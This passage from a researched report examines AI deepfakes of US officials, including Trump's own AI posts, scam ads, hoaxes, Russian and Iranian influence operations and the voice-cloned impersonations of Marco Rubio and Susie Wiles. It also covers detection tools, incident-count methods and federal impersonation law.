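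Critics reply that calling such posts jokes helps deflect objections to them. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that the videos "make a splash" and that Trump can call them parody if anyone asks. David Rand of Cornell University argued that calling the altered arrest photograph a meme presents it as one more cartoon and presumably shields the White House from criticism for manipulating a picture. Even Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's online work, said that people who are always online would recognize the meme but that "your grandparents" might not.

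The satire defense works only if the audience knows that the content is satire, so it suits the jet video but not the arrest photograph. It is also weak for the medbed video, since neither Leavitt nor Trump seems to have explained the joke. When religious supporters objected in April 2026 to a picture of Trump as a Jesus-like figure, he said he had thought it showed him as a doctor and did not claim it was satire. Clear labels would strengthen the defense, but Trump's posts rarely have them. In an Ipsos survey for Boston University, 84% of respondents wanted such labels on AI-made content.

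Some critics object even to posts that fool nobody. Henry Ajder, who advises companies on AI, told the Financial Times that a realistic fake can change how people see someone even after they learn it is fake. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argues, in an AFP story carried by Malay Mail (2026), that the images distract the public from war and rising prices. Her claim is hard to test, but the posts have at least not made Trump more popular with the general public. *Trump posts AI superhero memes* (Boak, 2026) cites a July poll in which 33% of adults approved of how he was doing his job, and only 15% approved strongly.

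### The ranking without Trump's own posts

Measuring how often other people fake Trump requires taking his own posts out of the 90. Neither Cybernews nor Resemble AI has published the figures needed to do this, but the table shows how much the result could change. It subtracts a number of incidents from both Trump's total and the overall total, and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

| Incidents removed | Trump's remaining total | Trump's share | Trump's position |
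|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 58% | First |
| 30 | 60 | 48% | First |
| 45 | 45 | 41% | First |
| 60 | 30 | 31% | First |
| 77 | 13 | 16% | Level with Rubio |
| 78 | 12 | 15% | Behind Rubio, level with Vance |

Excluding Trump's own posts could change his share of the incidents much more easily than his rank. If 25 of his incidents turned out to be his own posts and were excluded, he would lose his majority but still have five times as many as Rubio.

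The counts of his posts suggest that they could not make up 78 of the 90 incidents. The New York Times found 62 up to October 2025, some of them from before Cybernews's period began in March 2024, and the Financial Times found 18 for January through April 2026. The White House's 14 posts on X bring the total to 94, plus an unknown number from late 2025. To reach 78, nearly all of these posts would have to show Trump and have their own entries in the database, but many show Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi or no one at all. Almost none of the 90 incidents could then come from scammers and hoaxers, but the database certainly includes some of their work, such as the fake video of Trump leaving Walter Reed.

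Merging posts into shared entries would lower the number further. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents that has a single entry for these posts, *Trump Administration Uses AI-Generated Deepfakes for Political Disinformation*. Software grouped about 20 articles under it, most of them versions of one AFP story from November 2025 that covered many different posts, though one is about disinformation before a climate conference. Resemble AI evidently divides the posts into more entries, since it lists the picture of Trump with a "TRUMP 2028" sign as a separate case. Four in five of its 2025 incidents had coverage from only one outlet, so even a post that few reporters noticed could have an entry.

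Half of the 90 is therefore possible but probably on the high side. Even then Trump would have 45 incidents to Rubio's 13.

Removing everything Trump's account posted, and not only the pictures of himself, would also remove some of the Democrats' 37 incidents. His account published the video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero, as well as fakes of Pelosi, Senator Adam Schiff and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois. Officials with a single incident could drop off the list.

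Some of the remaining fakes of Trump would still be flattering pictures that supporters made and his account never shared. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, one of the researchers behind the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, told NBC News that both fans and critics make fakes of Trump and that, leaving aside sexual material, "the plurality of deepfakes are about Trump".

### Blaming AI for real footage

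On 1 September 2025 someone posted a video in which a bag appears to fly out of an upper window of the White House. An official told Time that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. The next day the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy showed Trump the video. "That's probably AI-generated," Trump said, saying that the windows are bulletproof and don't open, according to Fortune (2025). He then added, "If something happens, it's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

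The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named this the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common. The person doesn't have to prove anything, as long as the audience knows that such a fake could exist. Trump's own posts remind his followers of that every day. At the same press conference, Trump marveled at an AI video of himself growing from a baby into a man, which his account had shared that July.

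He has since used the argument about pictures from an Iranian school that US forces had bombed. The pictures seemed to show fragments of American Tomahawk missiles. When a Fox reporter asked about them in July 2026, Trump said that a mistake was possible but that the images might also be "AI-generated". Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, found no evidence for that. Such a claim counts as a liar's dividend only when the evidence is real. Trump has also accused the press of using AI to make a picture of him, in a post logged by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. So many fakes of him exist that such accusations will sometimes be true.

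Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a politician's real scandal. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. For comparison, other participants read an apology or saw no response.

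When the scandal was presented as text, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician among both supporters and opponents, and they worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They had little effect when the scandal was presented on video, and they didn't lower general trust in the media.

Judging by these results, Trump would have gained little by calling the White House video fake, because people could watch it. The pictures from the Iranian school fall between the two conditions, since still images are more direct than a written report but easier to doubt than a video. The experiments took place before most people had seen convincing AI video. OpenAI did not release Sora 2, which put advanced video generation on millions of phones, until the autumn of 2025. If participants trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, calling a video fake may work better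 now.

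## Fakes of Trump made by scammers, hoaxers and foreign operations

Other people probably made the fakes in more than half of Trump's 90 incidents. The documented cases include an advertisement for a government check that doesn't exist, a false report that he was in the hospital, and a comedy interview on a Russian military television channel.

### A $5,000 check from the president

In April and May 2025, an ad on Facebook and Instagram showed Trump promising "$5,000 per American". The advertiser, which called itself Relief Eligibility Center, had altered his words in video of a tariff speech he gave in the White House Rose Garden on 2 April. It made the clip look like a message from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, that Musk had reposted on X. The ad linked to a website that offered people the $5,000 check.

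*Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes the ad, drawing on a search of Meta's public archive of political ads. The advertiser spent between $2,500 and $3,000 on it and targeted people over 65 in more than 20 states. Meta estimates that the ad reached over a million users, so it cost less than a third of a cent per user.

The offer was plausible because Trump and Musk had talked earlier that year about sending Americans $5,000 each from DOGE's savings, and a viewer might well have heard about the idea on the real news. A president, unlike an actor or an athlete, can also announce a payment to every citizen.

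Nobody has established what people lost. The archive records what an advertiser pays, but not what happens after someone clicks. The group's researchers did follow up on another advertiser, Senior Health Daily USA, which used Trump's picture to promote a spending card. A chat agent called Emily told them they qualified no matter what they answered. It then gave them a phone number and a countdown, so any loss would come during or after the call.

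Fakes of famous people are relatively easy to spot. Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) cites research in which 72.7% of respondents recognized a deepfake of a familiar person, but only 43.9% recognized one of a stranger. A scammer can still make money when most viewers recognize the fake. If each victim lost $100, an ad that cost $3,000 would pay for itself with 30 victims in an audience of a million.

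Although Trump is the target of this scam, its victims are the older people who believed it. Meta eventually removed the ad for breaking its rules on deceptive business practices, but the archive doesn't show when. Meta requires political advertisers to prove their identity, give a US mailing address and disclose digitally altered footage of real people. The researchers found no such disclosure on this ad.

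They identified 63 scam advertisers in all, which had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads. Meta had removed ads from all of them within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. The company told The New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously and that scammers kept changing their tactics. In a letter to Meta that October, Representatives Dingell and Pfluger (2025) complained that it let repeat offenders keep advertising.

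Many of the 150,000 ads contained no deepfake, so the $49 million is a poor measure of how much scammers spend on fakes of Trump. Some of the advertisers sold hats and tumblers, and others put a narrator's voice over ordinary pictures of him. Several used fakes of Karoline Leavitt, Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to promote much the same checks, presumably to reach people who wouldn't trust Trump. All but Leavitt were serving officials under Cybernews's definition, so one type of fraud can add to the totals of both parties.

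Even so, a count based on press reports will include few such ads. Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical copies of one ad, and few reporters would write about any of them until someone investigated the whole network.

Scammers also use Trump to take money more directly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1153* describes YouTube livestreams in which a fake Trump at a NATO summit promised to double viewers' bitcoin if they scanned a code and sent some in. The database lists Trump and NATO among those harmed, along with the investors. Whether Trump is counted as a victim of such a scam therefore depends partly on who keeps the records.

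### The video from Walter Reed

The fake video of Trump leaving the hospital in April 2026 built on an existing rumor. Over the Easter weekend two weeks earlier, people on social media had claimed that he was at Walter Reed and that police had closed the roads around it. PolitiFact found that the county police knew of no closures and that the hospital's naval base had issued no alerts about any. Someone had added an AI-generated photo to the rumor before the video seemed to confirm it.

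Tuquero (2026), in *Facebook users shared a supposed video of Trump at Walter Reed hospital*, found the best evidence against the video in the footage itself. When it zooms in, the text on the hospital's sign is gibberish. The logo matches none the hospital has used, and the hospital's communications office said its real signs look different. Tuquero also ran the clip through Google's Gemini, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in their output.

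The sign and the watermark showed that the video was fake. The other evidence was weaker. Trump's calendar listed a policy meeting on 20 April, and he gave CNBC an interview the next day, but by phone. His Truth Social account stayed active, but his staff can post for him. The White House called the video fake, but it might have said the same of a real one, since Trump has talked of blaming AI for bad news. On their own, these facts would have shown only that nobody had confirmed a hospital visit.

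Nobody has identified the video's maker. The Facebook accounts that shared it included Baby Bundle and Encouragement in the Lord, which suggests some people spreading it wanted traffic more than to hurt Trump. A president's collapse would matter to almost everyone, so a fake video of one will attract clicks from his supporters as well as his opponents. Trump was the target and arguably a victim, along with any viewers who believed he was seriously ill.

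#### How far to trust the detection tools

Google's SynthID watermark is very useful when it is detected. It is part of the image data and survives screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used it to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, even though users had screenshotted it and shared it across platforms.

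A negative SynthID result proves very little. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) points out that a watermark helps only if the image generator adds one and the detector can recognize it. OpenAI joined the program in May 2026, but a hoaxer can choose a tool whose maker hasn't. A watermark also doesn't always mean that the whole scene is invented, because someone may have used AI to edit a real photograph, as with Trump's picture of the White House column.

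Other detectors, including Resemble AI's, look for traces that AI generators leave behind and estimate how likely a file is to be artificial. They can catch fakes without a watermark, but they sometimes miss fakes or flag real recordings. Fact-checkers therefore look for other evidence too. Lead Stories (2026) ran a clip of Trump asleep at the White House Correspondents' Dinner through a detector made by Hive, and also used a reverse image search, which led to the original. A satirist had posted it on YouTube with snoring noises and a "Made with AI" notice, and a picture from it had then spread on Facebook as if it were real.

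Finding a fake's source is often more convincing than any detector's score. In January 2026, days after the capture of Venezuela's leader, a Facebook post shared supposedly leaked audio of Trump yelling at advisers to start a war rather than release the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The post drew more than two million views. PolitiFact found the same audio in a TikTok video from November 2025. The clip ended with a genuine recording of Trump saying he had been shouting at people, which made the invented part easier to believe.

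Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has used both methods on videos of Trump criticizing Prime Minister Keir Starmer. In *Fake video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer's leadership is AI-generated*, an expert noted that the cloned voice lacked breaths, pauses and Trump's habit of slowing down at the end of sentences. For *Another AI-generated video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer circulates online*, Full Fact found the original footage, in which Trump was talking about a shooting in Minneapolis and never mentioned Starmer. Better voice cloning will remove the flaws in the voice but not the mismatch with the original footage.

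These videos fake Trump to attack Starmer. Their makers used him because a rebuke from an American president would be news in Britain.

None of these fact-checks measured how many people believed the fakes. Many of the two million views of the Epstein audio could have come from people who took it as a joke.

### Russian operations that use other faces

Two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, produce many of the fake political videos that researchers trace to Russia. Storm-1516, which researchers link to Russian military intelligence, typically plants an invented story on a website that imitates a news outlet and then has anonymous X accounts spread it, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, analyzed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025. Matryoshka is a network of automated accounts that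 spreads videos with stolen logos and cloned voices.

Their known videos for the November 2026 midterm elections mainly imitated or smeared people other than Trump. In September, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos in which celebrities appeared under the CNN logo, called Democrats criminals and urged people not to vote for them. Lautman (2026) wrote in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that the makers had put altered audio over real footage of actors such as Sarah Jessica Parker and Christopher Lloyd. Other videos imitated Cher and Robert De Niro. Trump would have been a poor choice for this message because he delivers it himself, so it would be much less surprising from him than from De Niro.

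In October, Storm-1516 spread videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexually assaulting a pupil. The real former student said the videos were fake, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

All of this happened after Cybernews published its count, but the same count in November would have missed these videos because Cher and De Niro hold no office and Talarico was not in Congress. If the Talarico videos imitated the former student's face and voice, he was also their victim without being the person imitated.

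Matryoshka relies even less on fakes of famous politicians in its work on Ukraine. It has imitated academics most often, probably because they have authority but few people know what they sound like, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*. That fits the finding that people are worse at spotting fakes of strangers. It also means that a count of fakes of officials is a poor measure of how much a foreign operation produces.

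A fake can also be about Trump without imitating him. In March 2026, a four-day-old website posing as the broadcaster Euronews published a story claiming that the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar had called Trump a senile grandpa. Lead Stories' *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'* (2026) found that he hadn't, and noted that both Russian operations use copied news sites. Cybernews probably searched a database by name, and such a search could return a story like this under "Trump" even though it misrepresents Magyar.

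The reach of the celebrity videos is doubtful. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found bots inflating the view counts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that some posts reached 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. According to a Washington Post report listed by the AI Incident Database, an earlier study of 135 Matryoshka posts found that 134 drew little attention. One of the Talarico posts passed 1.3 million views, but Storm-1516 also uses bots, so that count may be inflated too.

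### Trump on Russian television and in Iranian cartoons

The clearest case of a foreign state imitating Trump is *PolitUkladchik*, a weekly show that the Russian channel Zvezda began in August 2025. Russia's Ministry of Defense owns the channel, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. An AI version of the journalist Natalia Metlina presents the show, and the fourth episode included an interview with a deepfake Trump who spoke fluent Russian. The fake Trump said that Ukraine could have won the war by building a casino with golden toilets on Red Square, where Russia's oligarchs would play poker and forget about the fighting.

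A caption saying that AI had made the interview possible stayed on the screen throughout. *A Deepfake First*, by the GDELT Project, which monitors news broadcasts around the world, warned that someone could hide the caption and pass off an excerpt as real. Kalev Leetaru, who found the show, told 404 Media that it was "pretty clearly a comedic interview", and nobody seems to have mistaken it for anything else. But the GDELT Project's *Russian Television "Interviews" Deepfake Macron & Boris* reports that a week later the show interviewed fakes of Emmanuel Macron and Boris Johnson without captions.

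The show's stated aim is to wage an information war against the West, but its audience is mainly Russian, according to Worldcrunch. Trump's likeness is useful for that aim because viewers already know how he boasts and repeats himself, so a writer can use him to make American policy look absurd. Trump is the target, but the victim, if there is one, may be the Russian public that the show is meant to influence.

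Iranian videos of Trump reached many more people. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a Tehran outlet called Explosive Media began publishing AI videos in English that mocked Trump with Lego-style figures. RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign disinformation, says in its report *Explosive Media* that at least 83 million people watched them that month. But the unit also gives 83 million as the number of views, and the number of people may be lower because one person may watch several videos. Only about 4% of the views came from accounts in Russia or Iran.

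RRM Canada connected the outlet to the Iranian state mainly through a man who appears to be one of its presenters. He had worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's national security council. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told Fortune (2026) that anyone who could upload such videos despite Iran's internet restrictions must be cooperating with the government. Explosive Media has claimed to be independent, but its representative told the BBC that the government was a "customer", according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

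Tuquero (2026) reported that many accounts that spread false claims about the war have no known connection to Iran, and that some in India and Pakistan seem to do it for money. The Trump administration has closed offices at the FBI and the State Department that tracked foreign influence, so databases may now list some state-made fakes as the work of unknown people.

Like the cartoons that Trump posts, the Lego-style videos are deepfakes only in a loose sense. They serve as ridicule, and Trump is a useful target because he is the face of the war. Myers, Hsu and Thompson write in *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* that the effect of Iran's wider campaign is hard to measure, though experts believe it increased anger about the war in the United States and elsewhere.

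### A fake that deceived a lawmaker

The best evidence that a fake Trump fooled someone in power comes from a video with no known link to a state. On 22 January 2025, Trump threatened Russia with tariffs and sanctions if it didn't end the war in Ukraine. The next day BAZA, a Ukrainian Telegram channel, posted a fake video in which he seemed to go much further, reminding Vladimir Putin how Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had died.

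The first version of the video had the logo of the Russian state channel Rossiya-1 and a Russian voice-over, as if the channel had already broadcast it. BAZA then posted what it called the original, without the logo or voice-over, "so that people don't think it is a deepfake", according to EBU Spotlight's *Video of Trump threatening Putin is deepfake*. BAZA later admitted the video was fake and said it was meant to demoralize the "most active Russians".

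Trump was the target, and the intended victims were Russians who believed that he had threatened their president's life. At least one Russian, the member of parliament Andrey Isayev, apparently believed it. VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* reports that Isayev complained about the threat on Rossiya-1 itself on 27 January. He added that Trump should remember what happened to John F. Kennedy.

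## The impersonation of Marco Rubio in calls and messages

Most of the fakes of Trump described so far were public, so fact-checkers could find and examine them. Marco Rubio came second in the Cybernews count with 13 incidents, but the best-known case involving him was private. In June 2025, someone sent messages imitating his voice to a few powerful people. Outsiders know about it only because journalists obtained a State Department cable, and the recordings don't seem to have become public.

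### The fake secretary of state on Signal

The impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", which is not Rubio's real email address. The Washington Post broke the story on 8 July in Hudson and Natanson's article *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*.

The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. On 3 July the department warned all its embassies and consulates. It thought the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts", according to the cable as quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Nobody is known to have had a live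 conversation with the fake Rubio. The published parts of the cable describe only voicemails and texts, although many headlines referred to calls.

The messages may not have fooled anyone. Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that an unnamed official had told the Associated Press the hoaxes were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". But the official had some reason to play the case down, and Hudson and Natanson wrote that it was unclear whether any recipients had replied. The department declined to name the recipients, so reporters couldn't easily ask them.

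Later accounts were less careful. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers 'Bullseye and Bait' in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025) says the recordings deceived "at least five government officials and three foreign ministers". It counts eight people instead of five and describes them as deceived rather than contacted.

Cybernews got the suspect wrong. Its story from that week, *Russian actors suspected of AI deepfakes impersonating US State Secretary Marco Rubio* (2025), blames Russia in the headline and first sentence, then attributes the messages to an unknown person. Hansler's CNN story, *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*, explains that the cable covered two campaigns. In the other one, hackers linked to Russia had posed since April as an invented State Department official to get into the Gmail accounts of scholars, activists, journalists and former officials.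 CBS News describes that campaign as unrelated. Because the official was invented, the hackers made no deepfake of a real person.

In July 2025, the authorities did not know who had impersonated Rubio. The department's security bureau was investigating, and no arrest or charge appears to have followed.

### Susie Wiles and the FBI's warnings

In May 2025, a month before the fake Rubio appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received texts and calls from someone impersonating Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, from a number that wasn't hers. Some who answered the calls heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*.

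Some recipients at first thought the texts were official requests. The impersonator asked one lawmaker for a list of people Trump could pardon, according to The Western Journal's summary of The Wall Street Journal's report. The impersonator also asked questions Wiles could have answered herself, as the Washington Examiner noted in *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The FBI told the White House that it didn't suspect a foreign country.

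Many recipients were suspicious, and several contacted the White House to check. The White House first learned of the impostor from them, an official told Collins and Treene for their CNN report, *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*. Trump made light of the impersonation of Wiles, saying, "There's only one Susie." Wiles believed that someone had hacked her personal phone and its contact list, because the impostor approached only prominent people on that list. If she was right, the list was probably more useful to the impostor than the cloned voice, because senators' and chief executives' private numbers are much harder to get than a recording of Wiles.

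This impostor seems to have reached more people than the fake Rubio did. But the Cybernews count excludes White House staff, so it doesn't include her case.

The FBI had already warned the public in May that impostors had been posing as senior officials since April, sending texts and AI-generated voice messages to current and former officials and people they knew. An impostor who gets into one official's account also gets that person's contacts and can use them to approach more targets, according to the part of the warning quoted in *US Government officials targeted with texts and AI-generated deepfake voice messages* (Paganini, 2025).

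In December the FBI said the activity dated back to at least 2023. Its alert, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), describes impostors who pose as White House, Cabinet and state officials and members of Congress, and who also contact officials' relatives and friends. The impostors chat about a subject the recipient knows well, or raise the possibility of a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Then they ask for money, personal documents, introductions or access to an account.

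The FBI calls these impersonations a "campaign", but several unconnected groups could be using the same trick. It doesn't give the number of cases or name the officials. The State Department said only that the Rubio messages resembled earlier activity that the FBI was investigating.

By October 2026, the FBI was warning about similar impersonation aimed at ordinary voters. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes fake political committees, investment schemes and voter registration pages that scammers set up before the midterm elections.

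### Why voice cloning suits this fraud

Voice-cloning software needs very little recorded speech. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Washington Post that 15 to 20 seconds is enough. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave a figure of 30 seconds in Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice*. Hours of Rubio's speeches are online, so he can't protect himself by keeping his voice private.

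A fake voice is also easier to pass off in a voicemail than in a live call, where the recipient can interrupt or ask about something only the real person would know. Farid said that voicemails are particularly effective because they are "not interactive". They contain no face or background to inspect either.

The recipients' habits also helped the impersonator, because American officials used Signal so widely in 2025 that a message there from the secretary of state wasn't obviously odd. That March, the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which Rubio and other officials discussed strikes on Yemen. Signal's encryption keeps outsiders from reading a conversation, but it doesn't prove that the person at the other end is who they claim to be.

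Unlike the fake Trump ads, this fraud doesn't need a huge audience, since an impostor who writes to five officials may need only one reply. But those recipients may know the real person and can usually reach his or her office, which is how the Wiles impersonation was exposed.

The FBI's most useful advice is to find a phone number for the supposed caller independently and ring it, which works no matter how good the clone is. The FBI also advises people to agree on a secret word with family members, never to share login codes, and to confirm who is asking before sending money or sensitive information.

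The FBI's December 2025 alert gives weaker advice on spotting fakes. It recommends looking for distorted hands or feet, a clue that was already out of date. Farid had criticized the same tip, from an FBI warning a year earlier, in an NBC News article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished as *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). "None of that stuff works," he said. The tip also doesn't apply to voicemails. For audio, the FBI recommends listening closely to tone and word choice, but concedes that a clone and a real voice can sound nearly identical.

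The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the FBI after the Wiles case, saying it should do more to recommend the stronger protections already built into most phones.

### A false threat and a row of costumes

On 28 February 2025, Trump and Vance berated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in the Oval Office while Rubio sat silently on a couch. That meeting led to two very different kinds of Rubio fakes.

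The first was a doctored CNN interview. An X account that was asking for money, supposedly for Ukraine, posted it on 4 March. The video begins with a real exchange in which the anchor Kaitlan Collins asks Rubio what Zelensky should apologize for. It then switches to a shot of the Oval Office, and a voice like Rubio's vows to persuade Elon Musk to cut the Ukrainian army off from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Because Rubio is no longer on screen, the maker didn't have to match the words to his lips.

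There is strong evidence that the clip is fake. AFP's *Fake Marco Rubio audio on Starlink, Ukraine spreads online* (2025) compared it with the original footage and the State Department's transcript, in which Rubio never mentions Starlink. CNN said it had not broadcast the clip. Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, ran the audio through detection software and judged it "very likely AI-generated". He also noticed that the background noise and the echo of Rubio's microphone disappear when the picture changes.

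The threat was believable because the US had just suspended military aid to Ukraine, and Musk had threatened Ukraine's Starlink service before. The clip spread in English, French and Polish. Ukraine's official disinformation center also exposed a forged image of a CNN article and said it was meant to spread panic and demoralize the army, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Neither AFP nor the center identified who made the clip.

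The other fakes are jokes. In a photograph from the meeting, Rubio sits stiffly on the couch with his hands in his lap. Starting in January 2026, people edited it to dress him for each new job Trump might give him, such as president of Venezuela. Many of these pictures were AI-generated, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. For Rubio's birthday in May, Trump and the White House staff gave him a gold-framed collage of their 68 favorites, according to Axios' *"Rubio Realizing" memes become a White House gift* (2026).

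Rubio is the target of every AI-made picture in the collage. He said he "hated" the original photograph but found the jokes funny, and they may even have helped him. Sarah Longwell, a critic of the administration who runs focus groups, told a podcast that the jokes had made voters see him more positively.

### What a single entry can hide

The Signal messages, the Starlink clip and a picture of Rubio dressed as a samurai can each be one incident. The database entries for the Signal case show how much depends on the unit:

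| What is counted | Total for the Signal case |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 |
| People contacted | At least 5 |
| People who got a voicemail | At least 2 |
| News reports listed by the AI Incident Database | 23 |
| Entries in the OECD's automated monitor | At least 2 |

The AI Incident Database groups its 23 reports of the impersonation under one entry, *Purported AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio*. Its editors also call the case a variant of an earlier incident, so under a stricter policy it might not have had its own entry.

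The OECD's software created two entries on the impersonation of Rubio, *AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025) and *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Marco Rubio in Political Scams* (2025). The second entry calls him a senator and has seven articles, including one on a Danish copyright law and another on the launch of a detection product. One of the seven, from a student newspaper, describes a viral fake clip of Rubio, but this could be either another deepfake or a garbled account of the Signal case.

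The AI Incident Database's page on *Marco Rubio* lists two incidents, the Signal messages and the Starlink clip, while the Cybernews count has 13. Cybernews hasn't published a list identifying the other 11. Some may be couch pictures, which became popular about three months before the count came out. Others may be duplicate reports of the Signal messages that Resemble AI failed to merge.

Some trackers list joke pictures individually. AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, has a page titled *Deepfake of Marco Rubio in FIFA World Cup 2026 referee uniform*, which shows him on the couch in a yellow jersey. The company's software rated the picture 86% likely to be AI but only 16% likely to be a deepfake. In a database that worked this way, the White House's birthday present could count 68 times as much as the approach to three foreign ministers.

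A count based on press reports is much less likely to include private calls and messages than joke pictures, which are public from the start. A minister who has answered a fake Rubio has good reasons to keep quiet. The FBI has described almost three years of such messages, but only a few cases have become public in any detail.

The count covers only deepfakes of serving US officials, so it leaves out cases where someone impersonates a foreign official to deceive an American one. In 2024, according to The Cipher Brief, someone used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, to deceive Senator Ben Cardin, apparently hoping to draw out sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. Rubio's 13 incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often criminals or spies use his voice.

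### The law on impersonating officials

Pretending to be a federal official was a crime long before voice cloning. Section 912 of the federal criminal code, in Justia's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020), sets a maximum of three years in prison. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant falsely pretended to be a federal officer or employee, and either acted as one or used the pretense to demand or obtain something of value.

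The law doesn't mention AI, but it still applies because cloning a voice is another way of pretending to be someone. A demand is enough, even if no one hands anything over. Whoever posed as the secretary of state and invited officials to talk on Signal was arguably acting as him, though a court might require more than an invitation.

Section 912 covers only the impersonation of federal officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Personation*, so it doesn't apply to cloning a governor's voice, although fraud laws may. The Starlink clip would also be difficult to prosecute under the section, because its maker faked Rubio's words but didn't ask anyone for anything in his name. Prosecutors rarely use the section. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists 21 prosecutions from October 2025 through June 2026.

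Two weeks after the Rubio story broke, Representative Yassamin Ansari and five colleagues introduced the *AI Impersonation Prevention Act of 2025*. The bill would add a paragraph to section 912 making it a crime to knowingly use AI to impersonate a federal official and thereby produce materially false or misleading content. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that the impostor acted as an officer or wanted something of value, so the bill could cover the Starlink clip. The maximum sentence would still be three years.

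The *AI Impersonation Prevention Act of 2025* protects satire only if it carries a clear disclosure that it isn't real. But the bill defines impersonation as content reasonably likely to make another person believe it is authentic, and a picture of Rubio as a member of the band Kiss is unlikely to qualify. The bill's last recorded step is its referral to the House Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's page on it.

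Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn cited the Rubio and Wiles cases when they proposed a broader bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, in November 2025. It would raise penalties for several kinds of AI fraud. Imitating a federal official with AI could bring three years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2025).

Two other proposals would protect everyone, including officials, but only against impostors who intend to defraud. Rep. Vern Buchanan's office announced the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which covers digital impersonation of real or imaginary people. According to Sen. Capito's office, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would also write into law the Federal Trade Commission's existing ban on impersonating government officials. Capito sponsors the bill with Amy Klobuchar, who is fifth in the Cybernews count.

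As of 3 August 2026, none of these three later bills had moved beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The only enacted law it lists is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images. In May, however, a House committee approved several bills on AI-driven financial fraud, including one that would have agencies write a strategy, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026).

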